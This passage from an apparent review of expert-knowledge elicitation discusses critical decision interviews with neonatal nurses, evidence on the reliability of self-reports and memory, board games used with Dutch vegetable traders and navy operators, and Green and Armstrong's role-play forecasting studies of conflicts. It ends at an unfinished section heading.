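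Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses, who averaged 13 years in nursing and about eight in neonatal intensive care. The incidents the nurses described yielded 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time. These 25 fell into seven categories that were also missing from that literature. Crandall also helped write a training guide for nurses on the early signs of infection.

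Most of this seems to be relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the nurses could describe it when asked. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a similar example from weather forecasting. One forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, aircraft would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain such a rule, but anyone can learn it in a minute and check it against the airport's records.

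The nurses' cues need the same kind of check. The cues were new to the literature, but that does not mean they predict infection. To test that, somebody would have to count how often the same signs appeared in babies who stayed well, just as the passenger at the level crossing had to count the mornings without lorries. Interviews about babies who fell ill cannot provide that count.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), Militello studied how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that killed 20 to 40 per cent of those who developed it, according to figures she cites. Its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Militello asked each nurse first for a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then for one where they had suspected it wrongly, and then for one where they had missed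 it. These questions bring in false alarms and missed cases, which experts may not volunteer. However, her published tables sort the cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the baby had the disease, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

The interviews lasted one and a half to two hours each and covered about thirty incidents. Militello divided these into 117 stages, with a new stage each time the nurse's view of the baby changed. Nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29 per cent of the stages with the lowest level of concern, in about 45 per cent at the two middle levels, and in 19 per cent at the highest. Nursing texts often gave a single list of signs without separating early from late ones, and Militello used the interviews to put them in order:

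- One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, make the nurse start to suspect the disease and watch for more.
- Two or more early digestive signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually lead the nurse to tell a doctor or charge nurse, so that feeding can stop.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that the baby needs immediate attention.

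Nurse managers had nominated 14 of the nurses as experts, and the other five had one to three years in intensive care. To Militello's surprise, the two groups described much the same strategies. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn them. In that case the framework would be useful for newcomers but would explain little about what makes the best nurses better. Alternatively, the experts may notice more, in ways that neither they nor the interviewer could put into words. Five less experienced nurses are too few to decide between these explanations, and nobody tested either group on new cases.

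### Comparisons with ordinary questioning

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study allows a rough comparison between open description and structured questions. The nurses first described incidents and their methods of assessment without detailed prompts, and the cues they gave were vague or incomplete. The structured questions then brought out significantly more signs of illness. But the same nurses answered both times, and a second conversation will usually add something to the first. A fairer test would give half the nurses an ordinary interview of the same length instead.

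Other comparisons measure how well students learn from what experts say in cognitive task analysis, the family of methods for studying the thinking behind skilled work that includes Klein's interview. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* quotes several of these comparisons from a 2007 review by Richard Clark and colleagues. In one, a surgeon taught first-year medical interns to place a catheter in a central vein. Some interns heard a lecture based on a structured analysis of two experts, and the others heard the instructor explain the procedure from memory. The first group needed less help and fewer needle attempts on real patients, though some of the benefit may have come from using two experts instead of one.

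In a comparison of spreadsheet courses, students who learned strategies elicited from an expert scored 89 per cent on the final problems and took 29 minutes on average. Those who followed a commercial course with guided demonstrations scored 64 per cent and took 49 minutes. A third group, who worked on problems with an instructor available to answer questions, scored 34 per cent and took longer than the hour allowed.

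LearnLab also reports Lee's meta-analysis, which found a mean improvement of 1.72 standard deviations after training based on these methods. This large figure compares students before and after training, and almost any decent course would improve their scores. Lee found 318 studies, but only seven qualified for the analysis. The direct comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that structured questioning gets more teachable knowledge from experts than asking them to explain. They don't show how much of this advantage comes from any particular step, such as the timeline or the "what if" questions.

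### Can people report why they chose?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the main case against this kind of testimony in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position might have affected the choice, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

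Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third of them said the hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by naming a cause that seems plausible.

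In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many who missed a swap gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

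In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people can report what they are attending to during a task, and can remember much of it if asked immediately after a short one. Reports become unreliable when people are asked for causes or general rules, or about something they never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, because they then have to infer an answer. They thought that saying whatever comes to mind during a task may slow people down but doesn't otherwise change their thinking, whereas explaining their thinking to somebody else does change it.

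Both sides can be right because their claims cover different questions. A nurse who says "his colour had changed" is reporting something she noticed. If she says "I called the doctor because his colour had changed", she is also making a claim about cause, and Nisbett and Wilson's evidence fully applies to that claim. Klein and MacGregor know Nisbett and Wilson's work and warn that "why" questions can make people seem to know more about their own thinking than they do. Yet their guide for fire commanders includes questions about how the officer selected an option and what rule the officer followed, which invite the same kind of causal claim.

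How much this matters depends on how the nurse's answer will be used. If colour change predicts infection, a new nurse should learn to look for it, even if the experienced nurse reacted to something else. But anyone who wants to predict what the experienced nurse will do next time needs to know the true cause. The nurse's stated reason could be tested in the same way as a player's in a game, by changing only the baby's colour in a written case and seeing whether the decision changes.

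### Hindsight, memory and repeat interviews

By the time of the interview, the expert knows how the incident ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were also told an outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it, an effect called hindsight bias. In a second study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their predictions. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

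Hindsight bias is moderate but persistent. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A nurse whose patient turned out to have an infection may remember a faint worry as a firm suspicion and forget the signs that pointed the other way. Notes made in the baby's chart that night would help correct this. Klein and MacGregor likewise suggest checking fire commanders' timelines against incident reports.

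An expert's certainty about a dramatic incident is weak evidence that the details are right. For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003), Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin questioned 54 students the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again up to 32 weeks later. The students' accounts of how they had heard the news became less consistent at about the same rate as their memories of an ordinary event from the same days, but they still strongly believed that their memories of the attacks were accurate. Klein and MacGregor may therefore be too optimistic in saying that memory for critical incidents seemed good even after a year or more because people had thought about and discussed these vivid events.

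Reliability between interviews is a separate problem, and published agreement figures can give a false impression of it. In Militello's study, two people independently coded 24 of the 117 stages. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 for the cues and 0.50 for the nurses' actions. Two readers could therefore mostly find the same cues in one transcript, but these scores don't measure whether the nurse would have told a second interviewer the same story, or told it the same way a month later. Evidence on that is harder to find, and there is little nursing research to draw on. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found only eight separate studies.

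Interviewing more experts helps, but experts can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Cognitive Tools for Assessment and Learning in a High Information Flow Environment* (Lajoie, Azevedo and Fleiszer, 1998) found that expert surgical intensive care nurses reached the same decisions by very different routes, so an average of their reasons might not describe how any of them thought. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (Saravanan, Jones and colleagues) combined interviews with a Delphi study, which seeks consensus among experts, to design training in recognising sepsis. Seeking consensus can filter out one person's odd habits, but it may keep a mistake that the whole profession shares.

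### During play, on replay or weeks later

Researchers cannot schedule real emergencies, and few people will think aloud during one, which Klein and MacGregor give as a reason for interviewing people afterwards. An exercise removes these difficulties, so Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes could study commanders' thinking during simulated fires in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*. Organisers can also choose when to question participants, and the timing affects what the organisers learn.

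| When the player speaks | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud during play | The order of thoughts, including ideas that the player drops | Fast judgements may pass without comment |
| Watching a recording soon after | Cues and reasons at particular moments | The player knows what happened next |
| Free recall weeks later | What the player still considers important | Plausible reasons fill the gaps |

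Tamara van Gog and colleagues compared similar methods in *Uncovering the Problem-Solving Process* (2005). They asked 26 people to find faults in simulated electrical circuits. The participants thought aloud during some tasks, recalled their thinking after others, and after the rest recalled it while watching a replay of their own eye movements and mouse clicks. Unaided recall produced the least information overall, even though it came straight after the task. Thinking aloud drew out more reasons for actions than unaided recall did, and the replay drew out more of people's reflections on their own progress. The study counted what people said but could not show whether all of it was true.

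Polanyi's pianist suggests that thinking aloud might spoil a performance. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking improved their results. A facilitator who asks "why not the northern road?" in the middle of a game may therefore get a better plan than the player would have made alone. If the organisers want to record the player's usual judgement, they should save that question for the replay.

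The replay works best with a recording from the player's own viewpoint, paused at each decision point before the result appears. The facilitator can start with "what were you looking at here?" and leave questions about causes until the end. Most of what the player noticed and thought is hard to recover weeks later. BDM went back to participants about unclear passages in its 1980 transcript, and some accounts of games about the race to advanced AI rely on facilitators' recollections, so they depend on a second person's memory as well.

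Organisers can also have every player write down, before each result is announced, what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is. Later interviews cannot recover these predictions, and writing them down takes only a minute or two. The facilitator then has a fixed record to compare with the player's later account. If a player says on replay that the northern attack was obvious, but gave it a 20 per cent chance at the time, the facilitator can ask what the player could see then and what only became clear later.

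## Board games built to draw out working knowledge

The critical decision method requires a past incident and a person who can describe it. Two teams built board games to draw out experts' knowledge when one of these was missing. Researchers in the Netherlands met vegetable traders who could not say how they made their deals. An American team working with the US Navy wanted operators' advice on a system that nobody had ever used.

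### A trading game for tomato growers

*Do Gaming Simulations Substantiate That We Know More Than We Can Tell?* (Van Haaften, Lefter and colleagues, 2020) examines how Dutch growers sell greenhouse vegetables. Growers used to sell at auctions, where everyone could see supply and demand. Many now sell through grower-owned cooperatives to wholesalers, who supply the supermarkets. Growers and cooperatives depend on the wholesalers for information about the market.

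The researchers first interviewed 11 growers, as well as five people from cooperatives and six wholesalers. They interviewed each person alone because trade information is confidential and many people in the industry know one another. The interviewees could not explain how they traded and instead told anecdotes about their achievements and skills. The researchers identified 19 variables in the growers' transcripts, 26 in the cooperatives' and 27 in the wholesalers', including temperature, cost price and expected demand. An advisory board of eight growers and wholesalers, plus two consultants, then cut the list to 17, which went onto cards.

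In the game, cooperatives sell tomatoes to wholesalers. Each player picks a role and takes whatever information cards seem useful. The players then bargain over weekly contracts for seven minutes, making as many offers of price and volume as they like, while the game leader adds an outside offer. They then play a round on the day market, where a die raises or lowers the volume by up to 10 per cent. The cooperative with the highest average price wins, and so does the wholesaler with the most profit per kilogram. A wholesaler who fails to supply the supermarket pays a fine.

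Growers and wholesalers played four sessions between November 2015 and May 2016, with four to six players in each. After each session, the game leader discussed a different question with the players: which factors matter, how strongly they influence trade, how they affect one another, and what traders do to influence these factors.

### What the traders disclosed

In the second session every player took every card, and afterwards they could recite the figures. But while trading they mentioned only price and volume. The other cards may have made no difference to them, or they may have used the figures without saying so. Changing the number on one card would have helped to show which.

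The third debriefing revealed a gap between the harvest growers expect and the supply they announce. Some players attributed this to the weather, and others said that growers also consider the income they hope for. In the fourth, the players explained why they had changed their prices between offers, and in doing so described traders' tactics. Some traders announce less than they expect to have, store the difference and sell it later in the week. Others buy up produce and store it to create a brief shortage, so that cooperatives turn down weekly contracts and rely on daily ones. The following week there is too much on the market and growers get a lower price.

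Van Haaften and colleagues had no explicit rule for when a statement counted as tacit knowledge. They took the anecdotes in the interviews as a sign that the traders' knowledge was tacit, and treated what the traders said in the debriefings as that knowledge made explicit. This approach is too generous, because a grower who understates his harvest to get a better price presumably knows he is doing it and has good reason not to tell a researcher at their first meeting. Collins would call this a secret, the plainest sort of relational tacit knowledge. The players may have become more open because they had come to trust the researchers over several months, rather than because of the game.

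Growers who played wholesalers were content once they had covered their costs and made some profit, while wholesalers went for the highest profit in whichever role they played. This difference is a better candidate for knowledge that people use without stating it, because the researchers could see it without anyone putting it into words. However, each session included only one or two wholesalers, so the pattern may describe a few competitive individuals.

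### Realism as the players judged it

Some players also corrected the game, saying that a 10 per cent change in volume on the day market was far too small and that 30 per cent would be closer to reality. This could be checked against a cooperative's own forecasts and deliveries, but the researchers relied on the players' word.

Their later work shows why that is risky. For *The validity of simplifying gaming simulations* (2024), the Delft group tested a simpler online version, which kept the 10 per cent limit, on 18 professional traders at their own companies. All 18 said the data resembled reality, and those who found the game realistic gave the changes in volume as one of the reasons. *Game of Chains* (van Haaften, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) draws on ten interviews and what appear to be the same sessions, and reports that harvests differ from forecasts by 10 to 50 per cent. Both figures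 could be right if a cooperative pools many growers' harvests and the errors partly cancel out. But without delivery records, nobody can tell whether the players who objected to the 10 per cent limit were right or the ones who accepted it.

Sixteen of the 18 traders said they could act as they do in reality, but only ten felt they were in a normal working environment. Some missed being able to persuade the other side in conversation, or to award the deal to someone they favoured. If much of a trader's skill lies in those conversations, an online game of bids and counterbids will not draw it out.

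The online game revealed that the wholesalers had not realised how little information cooperatives have. Several wholesalers complained that the cooperative's role came with too little information, whereas people who worked for cooperatives thought the information was complete. An interviewer who asked wholesalers only about their own work could easily have missed this.

The 2025 analysis cannot show how much the play contributed, because it reports material from the interviews, games and debriefings together. Two researchers coded the transcripts and agreed on 82 per cent of the codes. They found seven kinds of trading strategy, of which price competition was the most common, and recommended a validation study to find out how widely traders use them. A simple first step towards measuring the play's contribution would be to list from the transcripts the strategies that came up only during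 or after play.

### A game about a system that nobody has used

In *A Wargame-Augmented Knowledge Elicitation Method for the Agile Development of Novel Systems*, Dorton, Maryeski and colleagues (2020) set out to learn what information operators would want on the screen of a completely new military system. They could not ask about past incidents, because there were none, and they had no mock-up to show anyone. Asking people what they would want did not help much either, because the answer depended on what the system would do, and the engineers had not settled that.

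Their answer was to state some assumed capabilities, such as the system's range and reliability, and have people carry out a mission with it on a paper board. They did this twice, with a different mission each time. Six to eight people of mixed seniority took part in each event, which lasted four to six hours. The board, markers and dice cost less than $150. The mission had three phases, and each phase went like this:

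1. The players work on the mission together, thinking aloud and asking the game master for any information they need.
2. Facilitators write each request on a sticky note. They use another colour for assumptions that the players or the game master make, for example about the weather or the enemy's capabilities.
3. During play, the organisers add injects such as a system failure, to see what information the players need in order to adapt.
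4. At the end of the phase the facilitators stop the game and read the notes back so that the players can correct them. They ask why the players needed each item, and what else would have helped if the mission had gone differently.

Dorton and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary game about the first smartphone. The players have to drive home from an unfamiliar part of town, pick up pizzas and give a party in the garden. The organisers add a flat tyre, and the players stop a passer-by instead of using the phone. An observer might conclude that drivers don't need a phone for breakdowns. But when the facilitators ask about it during the pause, the players say they would have phoned for help in bad weather.

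After the last phase, the players sort the notes by whether they would like to get each piece of information from the new screen, a crew member or another system. Each player then chooses the two most important items and places them on a chart by how often the crew would need them and how critical they are. The researchers later identify items that recur in several phases. They also keep audio and video recordings, pictures of the board at each turn, and notes on plans the players considered and dropped.

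Recording what players ask for is a good way to collect evidence because it shows what they want to know without making them analyse their own thinking. But the Dutch traders took every card offered and then discussed only price and volume. When requests are unlimited, people ask for information they don't need. Allowing each team only a few requests per turn would better show which information belongs on a crowded screen.

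The players' experience was with other equipment, so they tended to assume that the new system had the same limits, and the facilitators had to nudge them towards thinking about the new one. Nudging corrects the mistake, but it also means that the answers come partly from the facilitators. Dorton and colleagues plan to address this by interviewing players about the new capabilities before the game.

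Another difficulty was that junior personnel are less likely to contradict senior ones, so the facilitators sometimes asked the most junior person to start the sorting. But they did not collect separate votes, so the group's answer could still hide a quiet operator's disagreement. A flaw in the chart was that several items tied for first place, because the mission would fail if any one of them was missing.

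### What changed in the design

The developers learned that operators wanted some information kept off the new screen, partly to save space, so they avoided building unwanted features. Unusual situations that came up in play shaped the mock-ups, and the developers included them in the final interface and tested them with users. The game records also became the preferred way to introduce new engineers to the project.

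These results are useful, but Dorton and colleagues describe them only in general terms. They do not name the system, list the features the developers dropped, or give the results of the user tests. They say the method shortened the design work but give no figures and do not compare it with a similar project. A reader can accept that the games influenced the design but cannot tell from this account whether they improved it.

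Dorton and colleagues also report a survey of 50 people who had taken part in similar earlier events. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.54 that the sessions helped to uncover assumptions and 4.52 that they were fun. People who had more fun also tended to find the sessions more useful, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers think people enjoyed the sessions because the discussion was productive. It is equally possible that people who enjoyed themselves gave higher marks for everything. Either way, the survey did not measure what the organisers learned.

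### From the table to the screen

Handling each turn of the earlier board game took a lot of time, so the team built a digital version that moved some pieces automatically. Dorton, Tupper and Maryeski (2017), in *Going Digital*, assessed it with a questionnaire and by observing the players. Turns went faster, but players did not find the digital tool more useful, and the researchers saw no increase in the quantity or quality of the knowledge elicited.

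The time saved on moving pieces did not produce more knowledge, perhaps because the players had already been talking while somebody moved the markers. This is a guess, and the researchers left a proper measurement of the discussion to future work. Their result suggests that organisers should not pay for software in the hope of learning more from their experts. Dorton and colleagues add in the 2020 paper that people can place too much confidence in work they have done on impressive displays. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) likewise urge the American defence community to be careful about adding new technology to wargames.

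### Separating play from time with the expert

Neither project had a comparison group of experts who were only interviewed. The Dutch games came after the interviews, and a second interview might have brought out as much as the games did. Neither group checked the experts' statements against outside records. Van Haaften and colleagues could say only that the traders' accounts were new, because there was little research on tactics in this trade.

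A fair experiment would start with an anonymous written question about tactics, to find out what the traders know perfectly well but keep quiet about. Every trader would then have the same opening interview. After that, the researchers would put the traders into groups of four and assign each group at random to one of three activities:

- a group interview about real deals, using the critical decision method's probes
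- a discussion of the game's scenario and cards, without any trading
- the game itself, followed by a debriefing.

All three should take the same amount of time, including the time spent explaining the rules, and the same people should run them. Someone would then rewrite each new statement to remove any mention of the game, so that the people counting and judging the statements could not tell where each one came from.

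Suppose the group interview produced six new statements per group, the scenario discussion eleven and the game twelve. The concrete scenario would then account for five of the game's six extra statements, and organisers could leave out the trading. If the scenario discussion produced only seven, most of the gain would come from acting against an opponent.

The researchers should also count how many of the statements are correct. For example, the Dutch players expected that when day prices rise towards the end of a week, the next week's contracts will cost more. A few years of price records would show whether this is true. If the game produced twelve statements and four were correct, while the interview produced six and five were correct, the interview would be the better method, at least for anyone who planned to act on the answers.

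Ten groups for each activity would require 120 traders, but the Delft group found 18 for its online game. The navy method might be easier to test, since Dorton and colleagues eventually had more volunteers than places. Once the new system was in service, the researchers could use its logs to compare the information operators called up with what each group had asked for.

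## Role-play tested as a forecasting method

Unlike the board-game teams, Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, checked their players' results against real events. They gave people descriptions of real conflicts and counted how often each forecasting method picked the decision the parties had actually made. They came to favour simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and the researchers take the group's decision as the forecast.

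*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999 the government split another generator into three, and Contact wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading, but ignored the results because they contradicted the executives' own beliefs about the market. Contact's trading manager later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". The role-play had in effect given the executives a better forecast than their own judgement. But this is one manager's recollection, and people may be less keen to tell stories about role-plays that misled them.

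### From a briefing to a scored forecast

In 1975 Iraq and Syria came close to war over the Euphrates. Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which left less water for Iraq. Green rewrote the dispute with invented names, and *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) includes the full briefing. In it, Midistan has a new dam on the River Fluvium, and Deltaland, downstream, says the loss of water threatens three million farmers. Both countries have moved troops to the border, and Deltaland has threatened to bomb the dam. Concordia, a rich neighbour, calls a meeting.

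Five students make up a group. Two play Midistan's foreign minister and military adviser, two play their counterparts from Deltaland, and one plays the minister from Concordia. Each student reads a short description of their own role before reading the shared briefing. Midistan's minister learns that his government believes it has acted responsibly in a situation it did not create. Deltaland's minister learns how heavily his country depends on the river. Each minister plans with his adviser in private, and then all five meet. They can improvise as long as they stay in character and keep to the facts. At the end they match their result to one of three statements:

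- Midistan will release additional water.
- Deltaland has ordered the bombing of the dam.
- Deltaland has declared war on Midistan.

If time runs out, the players choose the statement they think their group would have reached.

The first statement is the closest to what happened, so Green counts it as correct. Nine of the ten groups (90 per cent) chose it. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people choose when the result also depends on other people's choices. Six of the eight who answered were right. Students who read the material and simply picked the outcome they thought most likely made 35 forecasts, of which 51 per cent were right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

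### The results over eight conflicts

Across the six conflicts in Green's first study, role-play was right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and unaided judgement 28 per cent. Game theorists beat role-players, by 84 per cent to 76, in a conflict where a drug company's directors decided what to do about a product and nobody played its customers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded this case because the two sides never interacted, and Green later did the same. Dropping a case after seeing the results is risky, especially when it is the only one that role-play lost. But the reason makes sense, and role-play had a large lead even with the case included.

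*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added the river dispute, a corporate takeover and an employee's complaint about her pay grade. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each of the eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
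| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players demand 55 per cent of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
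| Two countries dispute a river | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses reject a pay offer | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight. They cover 354 forecasts from students' unaided judgement, 101 from game theorists and 105 from role-playing groups.

A single role-playing group was still wrong more than a third of the time. When Green took the most common decision among all the groups that played each conflict, he got seven of the eight conflicts right. The game theorists' most common choice was right in three. Role-play failed on the artists' protest, where the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands but the groups most often settled on a smaller concession.

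Few people expected role-play to be the most accurate method. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median answers were 30 per cent for novices' unaided judgement, 40 per cent for simulated interaction (role-play) and 50 per cent for game theorists.

### What experts added

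Game theorists may know little about strikes or takeovers. In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real conflicts. The experts came mostly from mailing lists for specialists in fields such as conflict management, employment relations and forecasting. Using unaided judgement, the experts were right 32 per cent of the time, only four percentage points better than guessing.

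The experts also said how likely they would be to change each forecast if they spent more time on it. According to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time, and 35 low-confidence ones 41 per cent. With so few forecasts, the gap may be due to chance, so it does not show that confidence makes experts worse, but there is also no sign that the more confident experts knew more. The question is not a proper test of calibration either, because people can doubt their answer and still believe that more time would not help.

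Experts did better when Green and Armstrong asked them for past cases instead of an opinion. In this method, called structured analogies, each expert lists similar conflicts, rates how similar each is to the new one from 0 to 10, and notes which of the listed outcomes each case matches. The researchers use the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

Green and Armstrong illustrate the idea with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team on a school curriculum in Israel. The members predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team's own project took eight years. The man had the relevant knowledge but had not used it in his own estimate.

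Structured analogies were right for 46 per cent of 97 forecasts. This rose to 56 per cent when the expert could think of at least two analogies, and to 60 per cent when the expert also had direct experience of the closest one, although the last figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Experts made 22 forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. These were right 25 per cent of the time, while the researchers' rule was right 45 per cent of the time with the same analogies.

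These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the methods, because the researchers did not assign experts to them at random, and people who can recall two relevant conflicts may be better forecasters anyway. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse with the method than newer ones. Still, the results support asking experts about similar past incidents, as the critical decision method does. They also suggest that organisers should write down the outcomes of those incidents rather than leave the expert to weigh them up.

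### Thinking about a role and playing it

People trying to predict an opponent's decisions are often advised to stand in the opponent's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how the other parties would see the situation before predicting the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. Groups of novices who role-played the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

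This is the best evidence about why simulated interaction works. People who think through the roles consider the same points of view as the players, but nobody responds to them. Someone reading about the river can imagine Deltaland's minister threatening war and stop there, but a student playing the minister has to make the threat to another person, hear the reply and decide what to do next.

A simulation also takes more people and often more time, but the extra people and time probably do not explain the gain in accuracy. Experts who discussed their analogies with colleagues did no better than those who worked alone, and game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast did no better than those who spent less.

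Balck was role thinking in 1980 when he predicted how Russian soldiers would react to Gorman's obstacles. He probably knew Soviet troops far better than the naval students knew the parties in their conflicts, so the students' poor results may not apply to him. Even so, having someone play the Soviet commander against Gorman would probably have been a better way to forecast.

### The game theorists' objections

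Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002), in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, and another commentator, Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not threaten his preference for role-play. He later chose three new cases to match types of conflict that game theorists had made predictions about, such as disputes over shared resources and contests between a few familiar rivals. The game theorists' average score rose from 26 per cent on the earlier conflicts to 39 per cent on the new ones, while simulated interaction scored 63 per cent. This answers the objection only in part, because the game theorists' scores on the new cases ranged from 0 to 75 per cent and each was based on seven or eight forecasts.

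Another objection is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory. He had asked them to describe their approach, and five economics students rated how far the answers applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Green argues that the experts would have built formal models if they had thought it would help, but he accepts that a study requiring such models would settle the question. The economist Herbert Gintis told him that predicting decisions in individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". If Gintis is right, the results are a reason not to ask game theorists for such predictions, but only weak evidence against the theory itself.

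According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate, a critic named Bolton argued that designing a role-play requires knowledge of game theory. That overstates the requirement, since Green and Armstrong wrote most of their briefings from press reports and similar accounts. But somebody still had to decide who the parties were, what each wanted and what they could do. A good briefing may already contain much of the information that makes the forecast accurate.

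Armstrong's assessment defends Green's study at length, but he was hardly neutral. He and his colleagues had collected 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts. He also discloses that, with the editor's permission, he promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong invited researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the study.

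Green, Armstrong and their collaborators produced all of the results above, up to the role-thinking study of 2011, so that invitation still matters. They expected role-play to do best and ran the sessions themselves. In a better test, people who did not know the real outcomes would run the groups. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* mentions other successes, including a role-play by American officers about bombing North Vietnam, but a list of successes cannot show how often the method fails.

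### How far the results reach

The 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts, and ten groups playing the same dispute teach researchers little about other disputes. The direction of the result is still fairly secure, because simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be one in 256. If each conflict counts as one observation, the average lead is 31 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 41. All this assumes that the eight are typical of the conflicts people want to forecast, which nobody can check because the researchers picked them partly for the information available. Green did test whether he had picked cases that were unusually hard for game theorists, and found that role-play reduced their errors by about as much in the four easiest conflicts as in the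 four hardest.

Every forecaster also chose from a list of possible outcomes. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute was over, when they could make sure it included something close to the real decision. In a live crisis, the parties may do something nobody listed. The options were also coarse. In the nurses' dispute, management offered 5 per cent and the nurses wanted 7, and the correct answer was that "a compromise was reached". A hospital setting its budget would want to know the actual figure. When Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, most of them thought no option fully matched the outcome in three of the eight conflicts. He then scored the forecasts by how useful these people thought they were, and role-play still won, with 6.6 points out of 10 to the game theorists' 4.3.

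Scoring forecasts only by the option each forecaster picks can also hide a useful warning. Armstrong describes an earlier test on a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would be cancelled, while role-play gave 42 per cent. The talks ended in cancellation. Agreement was the likelier result under both methods, so both would count as wrong, but the role-play gave the institute much better reason to prepare for a breakdown.

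Some participants might have recognised a conflict and remembered how it ended. The football briefing named the National Football League and the leader of the players' union, and said that their agreement would expire in July 1982. The researchers asked participants whether they recognised the cases and excluded forecasts from those who identified them correctly, but this check could miss people with only a vague memory. Such memories probably do not explain role-play's lead, since participants using other methods could have remembered the strike too. Students using unaided judgement were right about it only 13 per cent of the time.

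### What the students' success means for expert exercises

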